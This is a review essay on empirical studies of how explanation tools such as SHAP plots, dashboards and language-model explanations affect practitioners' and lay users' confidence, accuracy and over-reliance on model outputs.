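Dashboard users were no more accurate than people with static plots and did not spend detectably longer on the questions, although they reported more effort and opened more than twice as many hints. They also rated their set-ups lowest for usability, and one complained that the Explanation Dashboard "required too many clicks for one small change". Kaur and colleagues conclude that people with static plots stopped early because the plots seemed easy, whereas people with dashboards gave up because the tools were tiring.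 Dashboard users averaged less than a minute per question, so the result applies to people who are new to a complicated interface and use it only briefly. Someone who had used the same dashboard for months might do better.

### Experience, confidence and scepticism

Experience with machine learning or explanation tools did not predict whether people settled for an answer that seemed good enough. People who had spent more hours with such tools chose fewer of the visually tempting wrong answers, but all the measures of experience together accounted for only about 9% of the variation in those choices.

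More confident participants tended to get fewer answers right (a correlation of −0.25), as did those more willing to use the data and model in practice (−0.28). People who suspected errors in the data or model tended to get more right (0.30). In the 2020 survey, by contrast, people who said they understood the plots also read them more accurately. The two results may not conflict, because the newer correlations pool all five groups, and people without a tool were both less confident and more accurate than the rest. That difference between groups could produce a negative correlation even if the more confident people within each group did better. Kaur and colleagues do not give the correlations within groups, and they present this part of the analysis only as a source of hypotheses.

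In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a follow-up that Kaur co-wrote, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues watched 12 experts and 11 novices explore SHAP plots of a Titanic model. Novices got 80.9% of ten questions right and experts 74.2%, with similar confidence (5.95 and 6.1 out of 7). The gap in accuracy could be chance in a sample of 23. The labels are also uncertain. The team meant to count people who scored 67% or more on an AI literacy test as experts, but seven of the eleven novices scored above that. The team moved people between categories when their interviews suggested a different level of skill.

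The observations of how people worked are more useful. Experts typically studied one representative plot and skimmed the similar ones, while novices read them all closely. Several experts blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly distinguished these from problems with SHAP itself. In the 2020 survey, people who saw scrambled explanations made the opposite mistake by thinking less of the model.

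### Guessing and tempting answers

Two of the five answers to each question counted as right, so a person choosing at random would score 40% on average. All four groups with tools scored within about four points of that. The counts and accuracy scores that Kaur and colleagues report give the following percentages for each type of answer:

| Type of answer | Random choice | No tool | GAM plots | SHAP plots | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
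|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20 | 55 | 33 | 26 | 25 | 18 |
| Plausible and accurate | 20 | 4 | 12 | 17 | 16 | 23 |
| Plausible but wrong (two answers) | 40 | 35 | 46 | 38 | 45 | 42 |
| Inaccurate | 20 | 6 | 10 | 19 | 15 | 17 |

The chance of guessing correctly cannot have inflated the gap, and probably made it smaller. Suppose people know a proportion $k$ of the answers and guess the rest at random. Their expected score is

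$$k + 0.4(1-k)$$

If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, a score of 59.2% would mean that they knew 32% of the answers, and the tool groups' scores would mean that they knew between 2% and 7%. The difference in knowledge would then be 25 to 30 points, larger than the 17-point gap in scores, although the real guesses were presumably not random.

The possibility that participants guessed weakens the evidence for satisficing. Kaur and colleagues say that satisficers choose for a reason rather than at random, and they take the many plausible answers in the tool groups as a sign of satisficing. But three of the five answers to every question were plausible, so random choice would produce 60% plausible answers, and people with tools chose them 59.6% of the time. If the answers are treated as independent, a chi-square test cannot distinguish the SHAP group or either dashboard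 group from people choosing at random. The GAM group, however, chose the accurate answer more often than chance would predict and the inaccurate one less often, so its members were getting some useful information from the plots.

The visually tempting answers could have inflated the gap, because a person who never looks at a plot is less likely to fall for an answer designed around one. But the table shows that they account for less than half of it. The share of wrong answers was 16.9 points higher among people with tools than among people without. The two tempting answers contributed 7.4 of those points, and the answer that was simply inaccurate contributed the other 9.5. Tempting answers account for about 11 of the 15 points lost by the GAM group but only about 3 of the 17 lost by the SHAP group. With different wrong answers, GAM users might have done nearly as well as people without a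 tool.

### Small groups and open hints

The estimates of the gap are imprecise because each group had only 22 to 25 people. Based on the reported means and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the GAM group's disadvantage is about 5 to 25 points, and the interval for the SHAP group's is about 8 to 26. A small study is more likely to reach statistical significance when chance exaggerates the difference, so the true gap may well be smaller than 17 points.

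The group without a tool could still get explanations if they looked for them, which also complicates the comparison. For the question about predicted income, they could open a hint containing a plot of the contributions, which the other groups saw in the question itself. Their notebook also included code for ranking the variables and a link to software that explains single predictions, which some of them used.

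The plot in the hint cannot have given this group an advantage over people who already had the plot. Other guidance in the hints might have helped, since this group opened about twice as many hints as people with static plots. However, dashboard users opened at least as many hints as this group and got only about two questions right. The hints may therefore have widened this group's gap with people who had static plots, but they probably do not explain its gap with dashboard users.

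### Who answered the survey

Kaur and colleagues recruited participants through social media, messaging platforms and mailing lists, and paid them with a $25 gift card. They accepted adults who rated their own machine-learning experience at 2 or more out of 7, and removed seven responses with spam-like text. Participants reported an average of 40 months of practice. The most common job was data scientist (35 people), and most of the others described themselves as machine-learning practitioners, software developers or researchers.

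Later work by Naqvi and colleagues gives some reason to doubt such self-descriptions. When they recruited through LinkedIn and machine-learning forums on Reddit, they received 400 responses with high scores on the test of AI literacy. Interviews showed that most of these people knew less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The team discarded that round and recruited through university newsletters, professional groups and personal contacts. Participants in the 2024 paper probably answered in 2022, since one of its questions is worded as if that year were "now". They had less opportunity then to get answers from a chatbot, but they could still have exaggerated their experience to earn the gift card.

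Unqualified people who guessed would have pulled every group towards 40% and reduced the gap. They would have widened it only if they finished the survey with a tool but abandoned it without one. That is quite possible, since the group without a tool had the most work to do. Kaur and colleagues worried about drop-out in that group and wrote hints partly to prevent it, but they don't report how many people in each group gave up. A group with many hurried respondents would look much like the SHAP and dashboard groups, which spent under a minute on each question and spread their answers almost evenly.

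People can do better with SHAP when they take their time. Naqvi and colleagues watched 23 participants, who spent about a third of their 68-minute sessions on the SHAP plots and answered 77% of the questions correctly overall. The questions and data were different, so this score isn't directly comparable with the 42.4%, but it suggests that people using SHAP plots don't always score near chance.

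### Judging a model's alerts with and without SHAP

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, had already compared people with and without SHAP on a narrower task, deciding whether an alert (a positive prediction, such as a warning of possible fraud) is correct. In their first experiment, 102 undergraduates on an introductory machine-learning course judged predictions that people earned over $50,000. Each student saw ten cases, each one first with the input values and the model's confidence score, and then again with a SHAP plot added.

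Students' accuracy was 59% before they saw the plot and 61% after. A further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five points in either direction, which is stronger evidence that the plot had little effect than simply failing to find one. However, the design probably made a small difference more likely, because students committed to an answer before they saw the plot.

The second experiment removed that problem by showing each case only once, with SHAP for half the participants and without it for the rest. The 57 participants were mainly graduate and PhD students in computer science or data science, with a basic knowledge of SHAP. They used 13 variables about a secondary-school student to judge whether a model was right to put the student in its positive class. SHAP had no significant effect on accuracy or reported effort, but the estimated effect on accuracy was very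 imprecise. For someone who would be right 60% of the time without SHAP, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 80% with it. That range includes both a loss as large as the one in the 2024 experiment and a substantial benefit.

SHAP did affect what people considered. For one student, 11 of the 29 participants who saw the plot mentioned the number of absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not see it. Weerts and colleagues found similar shifts in five of the fourteen cases, mostly towards variables with large SHAP values. In the first experiment, student groups cited the model's confidence score more often than anything except the input values. This may partly explain why the plots changed so few judgements. SHAP could also have made people accept more alerts, both right and wrong, without much effect on average accuracy.

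The experiments on alerts come closer to isolating the effect of a plot, because participants had the same information and the same task with and without it. In the 2024 experiment, people without a tool also read more documentation and wrote more code. Their better scores could mean that ready-made plots mislead practitioners, or that practitioners learn more about a model by analysing it themselves. An experiment to separate these possibilities would need a group that received the plots and also had to do its own analysis.

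## Why an explanation raises confidence

Kaur and colleagues blamed satisficing, the habit of stopping at a good-enough answer, for the poor scores of practitioners who had ready-made plots. Psychologists have described several other ways an explanation can make people more confident without making them better informed. Most of their experiments involved students or members of the public, and many are older than today's explanation tools. The proposed causes call for different remedies, so it matters which of them affect trained users.

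### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated their understanding of 48 items, including zips and can openers. They wrote a causal explanation of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they wrote the explanations. They also overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence cannot be the whole cause.

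Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people who can name the parts of a thing assume they know how the parts work together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* similarly describes how people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Both mistakes are easy to make with a SHAP plot. Someone looking at the borrower's two bars could feel she understood the model without knowing that the variables interact.

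Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion among lay users of SHAP. Participants played the part of private lenders. They explored a table of 16 loan requests that showed the model's predicted risk of default for each, with cells coloured according to their SHAP values. The model was a random forest, a combination of 100 decision trees, and used seven variables. The researchers supervised 40 people by video call, while another 107 took part online without supervision. Everyone repeatedly rated their own understanding of the model from 1 to 7:

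| Average rating | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

SHAP raised the online group's average by only 0.42. Those participants already felt they understood the model fairly well before they saw any explanation. Some of the rise may have come from participants spending more time with the loans, since everyone saw the predictions without explanations first.

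In the supervised group, 19 of the 40 people lowered their rating after writing an explanation, as Rozenblit and Keil would predict. In the online group, the average barely changed. Supervised participants spent an average of 10.9 minutes writing and online participants 6.7, and Chromik and colleagues conclude that self-explanation corrects people only if they are willing to make the effort. That is plausible, but the groups also differed in other ways. The supervised participants came from a university mailing list and had a researcher watching them, while the online participants were paid workers from a crowdsourcing site.

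The online group's ratings fell sharply only after people saw their results on eight questions about the model's outputs. Six questions had five possible answers and two had three, so a person who guessed would get

$$6 \times \tfrac{1}{5} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.87$$

right on average. Supervised participants got 2.85 right and online participants 2.66. Chromik and colleagues count the fall in ratings as part of the illusion, but it is weaker evidence than the fall after writing, because a poor mark would lower most people's ratings. The test also demanded more than many participants had claimed to know. A rating of 4 meant understanding which variables mattered more than others, and someone could know that and still not place a prediction within the right 20-point range, as six of the questions required.

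Chromik and colleagues did not report separate results for the minority of participants with practical knowledge of AI. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) studied the effect of expertise, though not with AI explanations, and treated people's college majors as their areas of expertise. People with more education accurately judged their understanding of merely familiar topics but overestimated how well they could explain topics related to their majors, apparently because they did not realise how much detail they had forgotten. A data scientist who studied Shapley values years ago might make the same mistake. However, a college major is a poor substitute for regular practice, so the result may not apply to specialists who use their knowledge every week.

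### Explanations without information

People sometimes respond to the presence of a reason without considering what it is. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter ask people at a photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed when she gave no reason, 94% when she said she was in a rush, and 93% when she said "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new.

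The empty reason no longer raised agreement when the favour was larger. Agreement was 24% with no reason, 24% with the empty reason and 42% with the real one. People seem to have paid attention to the reason when agreeing was more inconvenient. The experiment also measured compliance rather than belief, and a person can let someone go ahead in a queue without being convinced by the reason.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether explanations that carry no information affect trust in an AI system. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food with a real explanation, an empty one, or none. Those who saw empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who saw real ones. But with only about ten people in each group, the study had roughly a 50% chance of detecting a large difference of 0.9 standard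 deviations, so it is weak evidence that empty and real explanations affect trust equally.

Neither experiment shows what specialists would do. A data scientist who must approve a credit model is more like the person asked for the larger favour, and has more reason to read the explanation. When clicking through routine alerts late in the day, the same data scientist may be more like the person asked for the small favour.

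### The appeal of irrelevant neuroscience

Technical detail can make a poor explanation look better. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or a bad explanation. The bad explanations mostly restated the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain areas or scans that were irrelevant to the logic.

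The 81 participants without special training found explanations more satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience, especially when the explanations were bad. The 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course did too, and a semester of teaching did not remove the effect. The third group, 48 people with advanced training in cognitive neuroscience or related fields, did not find explanations more satisfying with the additions, and rated good explanations as less satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience.

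Later experiments reproduced the effect in non-experts and narrowed down its cause. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) found that adding brain images to the text did not strengthen the effect. *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2016) found similar effects in other sciences when an explanation included irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological finding. People may therefore assume that an explanation is better when it refers to smaller parts.

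An AI explanation can have the same appeal if it includes precise numbers or technical terms that a reader cannot use. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI and found that both groups placed unwarranted faith in numbers, though for different reasons. This casts some doubt on whether people trained in AI will resist irrelevant technical detail as the neuroscientists did. However, the study examined how people perceived different kinds of explanation and did not add irrelevant detail to otherwise identical ones, so the two results are not directly comparable.

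### Explaining a claim makes it more believable

Although people in studies of explanatory depth become less sure of themselves after writing an explanation, other research found that people who explain a claim become more sure of it. Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977), in *Social Explanation and Social Expectation*, gave participants clinical case histories and asked them to explain an event in the patient's later life, such as running for political office. Participants then considered that event more likely, even when they knew from the start that it was hypothetical.

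The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and argued that people who explain a claim have to assume temporarily that it is true. They then look at the evidence from that point of view and find it hard to give the alternatives equal attention afterwards.

These results do not contradict the work of Rozenblit and Keil, because the two concern different kinds of confidence. An analyst who writes a paragraph on why high earnings at exactly 38 make sense may find that she understands the model less well than she thought, yet become more convinced that the pattern is real and more confident in the model.

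The data scientist in the 2020 study who decided that the influence of age 38 made sense may be an example of this, but it is only an anecdote. Most of the experiments behind Koehler's review used students and did not involve software. To test his account with explanation tools, researchers would have to ask some experts to explain a plot and others only to read it, then compare how much each group trusts the model.

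### Agreement with prior belief

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, or to interpret evidence as if it did. It can affect how people read an explanation when they already have views about which variables should matter. Jalali and colleagues renamed their variables because of this problem.

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, tested this with counsellors at work in a European country's public employment agency. The counsellors saw a 95-variable model's assessment of each newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. They kept or changed that assessment, then rated their confidence in the final one from 1 to 5. Counsellors at three job centres also saw the six variables that SHAP ranked as most important to the model's assessment, while those at three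 other centres did not.

Wan and colleagues inferred what counsellors believed, rather than asking them, by using a regression to find the variables that best predicted the counsellors' final assessments. The seven strongest included age, previous long-term unemployment and receipt of a social integration subsidy. The researchers then counted how many of these seven were among the six in the SHAP explanation. They repeated the analysis with variables that seemed to lead counsellors to raise or lower the model's assessment.

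They report that SHAP made counsellors relatively more confident when the explanation matched their inferred beliefs. Their regression coefficients give the average confidence in each situation:

| Assessments | Variables in common | Without SHAP | With SHAP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | none | 3.88 | 3.63 | −0.25 |
| All | four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 | +0.03 |
| Counsellor raised the risk | none | 3.81 | 3.73 | −0.09 |
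| Counsellor raised the risk | two or more | 3.61 | 3.79 | +0.18 |
| Counsellor lowered the risk | none | 3.79 | 3.66 | −0.13 |
| Counsellor lowered the risk | two or more | 3.78 | 3.76 | −0.02 |

Wan and colleagues report an effect of 0.28 on a five-point confidence scale across all assessments. This is the difference between how confidence changed when the explanation matched the variables counsellors seemed to rely on and how it changed when the explanation contained none of them. Almost all of the effect comes from counsellors losing confidence in the second case. A matching explanation raised confidence by only 0.03, and the increase was clear only when counsellors increased the model's assessment of risk. The effect also depends on comparing extreme cases, since it shrinks to 0.03 when the comparison group includes every assessment with up to two variables in common.

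Wan and colleagues call the extra confidence unwarranted, but they did not test whether counsellors were right more often when the explanation matched their beliefs. Agreement between a counsellor and a model is a good reason for more confidence if they reached the same view independently, but a poor one if both learned the same mistaken pattern from the same kind of clients. That is quite possible here because the model learned from historical data. It may also be sensible for a counsellor to become less confident when the model relies on variables she considers irrelevant.

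The design adds further uncertainty because the researchers assigned job centres, not individual counsellors, to SHAP. A difference between the two sets of three offices could therefore look like an effect of the explanations. Wan and colleagues reply that such a difference could explain the result only if it grew with the number of shared variables. Their measure of belief is also indirect. Counsellors saw the model's assessment before making their own, so a variable that seemed to influence their judgment may have mainly influenced the assessment they were following.

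### Illusions of understanding among scientists

In *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) extend these ideas to researchers. They argue that AI tools appeal to scientists because they seem to overcome human limits on time, attention and objectivity, and that this appeal makes it harder to notice what the tools leave out. They describe three illusions. When a tool predicts or explains a phenomenon, scientists may think they understand it better than they do. They may think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tool. And they may regard the tool as objective, although its training data and its makers' choices reflect particular points of view. Messeri and Crockett warn that if many scientists adopt the same tools, they could produce more research while understanding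 less.

Messeri and Crockett base their argument on earlier research, including the research on explanatory depth. They ran no experiment to measure whether scientists who use AI overrate their understanding, so their paper gives a reason to test for this but is not evidence that it happens.

Others have made similar arguments about scientists working without AI. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a work of philosophy, argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientific thinking suffers from the same illusion as everyday thinking. Keil's *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) mentions recent views that professional scientists may not differ much from lay people in this respect.

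Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) go further in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, arguing that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. They think mathematical and computer models strengthen the illusion, because a model that predicts well seems to explain well. One of their examples is Isaac Newton, who correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was most likely but gave a verbal explanation that would have produced wrong answers for slightly different problems. The example shows that an expert can be right without a correct explanation, but not how often this happens. Their essay, like Messeri and Crockett's, contains no experiment on scientists.

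Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that formal models can instead expose the illusion, as can preregistration, the practice of recording predictions before collecting data. Both positions may be right. Writing down a model shows a researcher which steps were missing from the verbal theory, but a good fit to existing data can then give false reassurance. In practice, which effect a model has depends on whether the researcher makes a prediction that could fail.

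### Whether more effort would help

If people are overconfident because they have not thought hard enough, a tool that makes them think should help. Evidence from science education supports this. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, studied 244 physics students who watched an explanatory video. Students who then had to apply the ideas to new situations were less likely to overrate their understanding immediately afterwards (an effect of 0.69 standard deviations). The reported figures seem to come from comparing the same 89 students before and after the task, so rating themselves twice may account for part of the change. In a second experiment, tasks that only required students to remember the video worked about as well in the long term.

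Placebo explanations should also lose their effect when people read carefully, as the results for the larger request at the photocopier suggest. But careful reading doesn't help people who lack the knowledge to judge an explanation. Irrelevant brain facts still impressed the neuroscience students after a semester of studying the subject.

Koehler's account implies that effort can worsen overconfidence if people use it to defend one interpretation. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people to write down reasons before stating how sure they were of their answers. Writing reasons against the chosen answer improved calibration, while writing reasons in favour had little effect. A tool that prompts a data scientist to explain why a pattern makes sense might therefore help less than one that prompts them to explain how it could be an error in the data.

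An explanation can also raise confidence by agreeing with what people already believe. People who think a plot makes sense have little reason to examine it further, and if a tool forces them to, they may just find more support for their view. They may examine only the explanations that surprise them. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend changing what people believe, by training counsellors not to assume that an explanation describes a real-world cause and by showing them how earlier cases turned out.

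Existing experiments with explanation tools do not show which kind of effort helps. Dashboard users in the 2024 experiment reported extra effort that did not make them more accurate, but they may have spent it operating the interface rather than questioning the model. People may also skip a check that takes more time than it seems to be worth. In a better test, experts would get the same plot of a faulty model and the same amount of time, but one group would explain why the pattern is reasonable and the other why it might be wrong.

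### Which causes have evidence from experts

Agreement with prior belief has the most direct evidence, because the employment counsellors used SHAP on real cases in their own jobs. But they were specialists in employment, not machine learning, and the experiment measured their confidence but did not show that it was misplaced. For data scientists, the evidence is mainly remarks from observational studies.

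The evidence for an illusion of explanatory depth among expert users comes from two studies that each cover part of the claim. Chromik and colleagues tested SHAP with lay people, and Fisher and Keil tested people on their college subjects without an explanation tool. The findings on placebo explanations and on the effect of explaining a claim come from lay samples, so extending them to experts is an inference.

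Researchers have compared laypeople, students and experts directly only when testing the effect of adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations. The experts resisted it, but they were judging explanations in their own subject. Many users of explanation tools know either the method or the subject, but not both. A data scientist reading a SHAP plot of hospital records may not know the medicine, and a doctor may not know how SHAP works.

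## When explanations raise or lower acceptance of wrong answers

Extra confidence does harm when it leads people to accept outputs they should have rejected. The experiments that count such decisions have mostly involved crowdworkers and other lay people. Explanations increased over-reliance in some experiments, made no clear difference in others, and reduced it in a few.

### Explanations beside a confidence score

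Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that several earlier experiments had reported that explanations made people more accurate, but all of them used an AI that was considerably more accurate than the people it was helping. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with help from an AI that was itself right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, and they would do better still to leave the decision to the AI.

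Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Their 1,626 crowdworkers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for the answer, because no software could produce a reasonable one. Each group had about 100 people, who earned more if they were more accurate.

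People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, which was better than the AI alone. When they also saw highlighted words as an explanation, they were right 88% of the time, and the one-point difference could easily be chance. Explanations also made no detectable difference to average accuracy on the book reviews or the LSAT questions.

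These averages combine two opposite changes. On the beer review and LSAT tasks, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

The book reviews are an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people with explanations were 5% more accurate than people with only the confidence score. Most participants working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. This is plausible, since participants found out after each review whether they had been right, but the effect is small. The AI was wrong about only eight of the 50 reviews, so a 5% difference is less than half a review per person.

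The confidence score was also hard to improve on. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, so it was wrong on 28% of low-confidence reviews and 4% of high-confidence ones. Someone who carefully read only the low-confidence reviews would have covered nearly all the mistakes, which left little for explanations to add. Explanations might have seemed more useful if the AI had given no confidence score, or one that predicted its errors poorly.

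In one comparison, a researcher, rather than LIME, chose which phrases to highlight. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants found the researcher's highlights useful, compared with 38% for LIME's, but participants were no more accurate with them.

### Seeing a model's workings and missing its errors

An explanation can mislead people by arguing convincingly for a wrong answer, but even a correct description of a simple model can distract them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to estimate house prices with the help of regression models, and showed only some of them how the model worked. As Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) describe the result in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who saw how the model reached its prediction could be less likely to notice large errors, because they focused on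 the model's reasoning instead of the case.

Suppose a model for pricing flats adds a fixed amount for each bathroom, and a tiny flat has three. A reader who can see the calculation may check that the sum is right without asking whether anyone would pay that much for the flat. Someone who sees only the final price can judge it only against the flat itself, and so may be more likely to notice that it is too high.

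This result matters for the case for glass-box models because people overlooked the model's mistakes even though they could read the regressions directly and had no post-hoc explanation to mislead them. The finding concerns large errors, though, and does not mean that people should generally have trusted the model less. In a sample of the results that Bansal and colleagues reproduce, the average error was $331,000 for people working alone, $200,000 for the model, and $232,000 for people with the model's help. On average, people who had the model's help would have been more accurate if they had copied its price.

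### More detail about a used car

Mishra and colleagues used a more familiar task. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to each judge whether the prices in 16 used-car advertisements, which included photographs and specifications, were reasonable or too high. A language model also judged every price, and its answers matched those of three car experts, which the study treated as correct, for three quarters of the cars.

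One group saw only the overall verdict. A second group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. A third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and the fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation. The percentages for the two middle groups below follow from the counts that Mishra and colleagues report:

| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Final accuracy |
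|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

People with the richest display were five points more accurate than people with the plainest, mostly because they agreed with the model more often. They were hardly better at telling good advice from bad. People with the plainest display followed 67.8% of right advice and 56.2% of wrong advice, a difference of about 12 points. Those with the richest followed 77.4% and 64.6%, a difference of about 13. The break-even calculation from the start of the report gives an error rate of 53% for these figures, so the richest display would have lowered accuracy only with a model that was wrong more often than that. A person who followed all of this model's advice would have scored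 75% without any display.

The separate verdicts did more harm than the explanations. When Mishra and colleagues pooled the groups, participants who saw explanations followed right advice more often (74.6% versus 69.9%) and overrode wrong advice slightly less often (37.7% versus 40.0%), though theFALL in overriding could be due to chance. Separate verdicts increased how often participants followed right advice by a similar amount, but reduced how often they overrode wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The evidence for that reduction is modest, because each group made only 240 decisions about wrong advice and a test across all four groups did not detect a difference.

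Nearly all the harm came from cars on which the two separate verdicts agreed. For those cars, people who saw the agreement overrode 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% among people who did not see it. Where the verdicts disagreed, showing them made no difference. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the model was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or disagreed, so agreement was not evidence that the model was right. Participants could not have known about this selection, although both verdicts came from the same language model and could share its mistakes.

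### Whether checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had participants solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made the advice easier to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this in terms of costs and benefits. People can accept an answer, work the problem out themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer, and they choose according to the effort each option takes and what they stand to gain. On this account, over-reliance is partly a choice about where to spend effort. A simplified version of the idea is that a person checks when

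$$p \times q \times L > c$$

where $p$ is how likely the person thinks it is that the answer is wrong, $q$ is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, $L$ is the cost of accepting a wrong answer, and $c$ is the cost of checking.

Suppose a wrong answer would waste ten minutes, the user thinks one answer in five is wrong, and a check catches nine mistakes out of ten. A check then saves an average of $0.2 \times 0.9 \times 10 = 1.8$ minutes. Solving a large maze to check the answer takes three minutes, which is more than the check saves, but following a path that the AI has drawn takes only 30 seconds, so the check becomes worthwhile. If the maze is small enough to solve in 30 seconds, the drawn path saves little effort and should make little difference.

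An explanation can also discourage checking. If it makes the answer look reasonable enough that the user expects only one answer in 25 to be wrong, the expected time saved by checking falls to about 22 seconds, and even a 30-second check no longer seems worthwhile. The same explanation can therefore reduce over-reliance by making a check quicker or increase it by making a mistake seem unlikely. The account can predict which effect will be larger only if experimenters measure both.

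Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer. Mishra and colleagues cite research on cognitive forcing, a family of techniques such as asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's. These techniques reduced over-reliance, but people had to put in more effort.

### Whether the explanation allows a check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that an explanation improves decisions when it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that explanations rarely do this. A path drawn through a maze is an exception, because anyone can follow it and confirm that the answer is right by checking that the path crosses no walls.

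The highlighted words in the beer reviews showed what had influenced the AI, but a reader still had to read the review to know whether the reviewer liked the beer. Similarly, a SHAP plot of a loan application may correctly show that high debt raised the predicted risk, but it cannot show whether the borrower will repay. In the used-car experiment, the explanations described how the language model had reached its verdict but, as Mishra and colleagues point out, gave no further evidence about the car.

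The cost-benefit account implies that if people fail to check because checking is tedious, higher pay or a clearer display should help. Fok and Weld's claim implies that if the explanation contains nothing that would reveal a mistake, $q$ is close to zero and more effort will be wasted. Most SHAP plots and saliency maps seem to contain nothing that would reveal whether a particular prediction is wrong. They may still help with other questions, such as whether the model relies on a variable it should ignore.

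### Explanations from language models

Language models can write an argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how such arguments affect people who cannot verify the answer. The researchers recruited high-school graduates and gave them difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from a model, four of which were wrong.

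The study had five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. Another saw the reasoning trace, the long text that the model DeepSeek R1 generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The other two saw an explanation that a second model wrote afterwards, which supported the answer in one group and gave arguments on both sides in the other.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
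|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points. The full reasoning trace barely changed acceptance of wrong answers but raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points, and it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided arguments did. Two-sided arguments are still preferable where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one,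 because people who read them accepted the fewest wrong answers.

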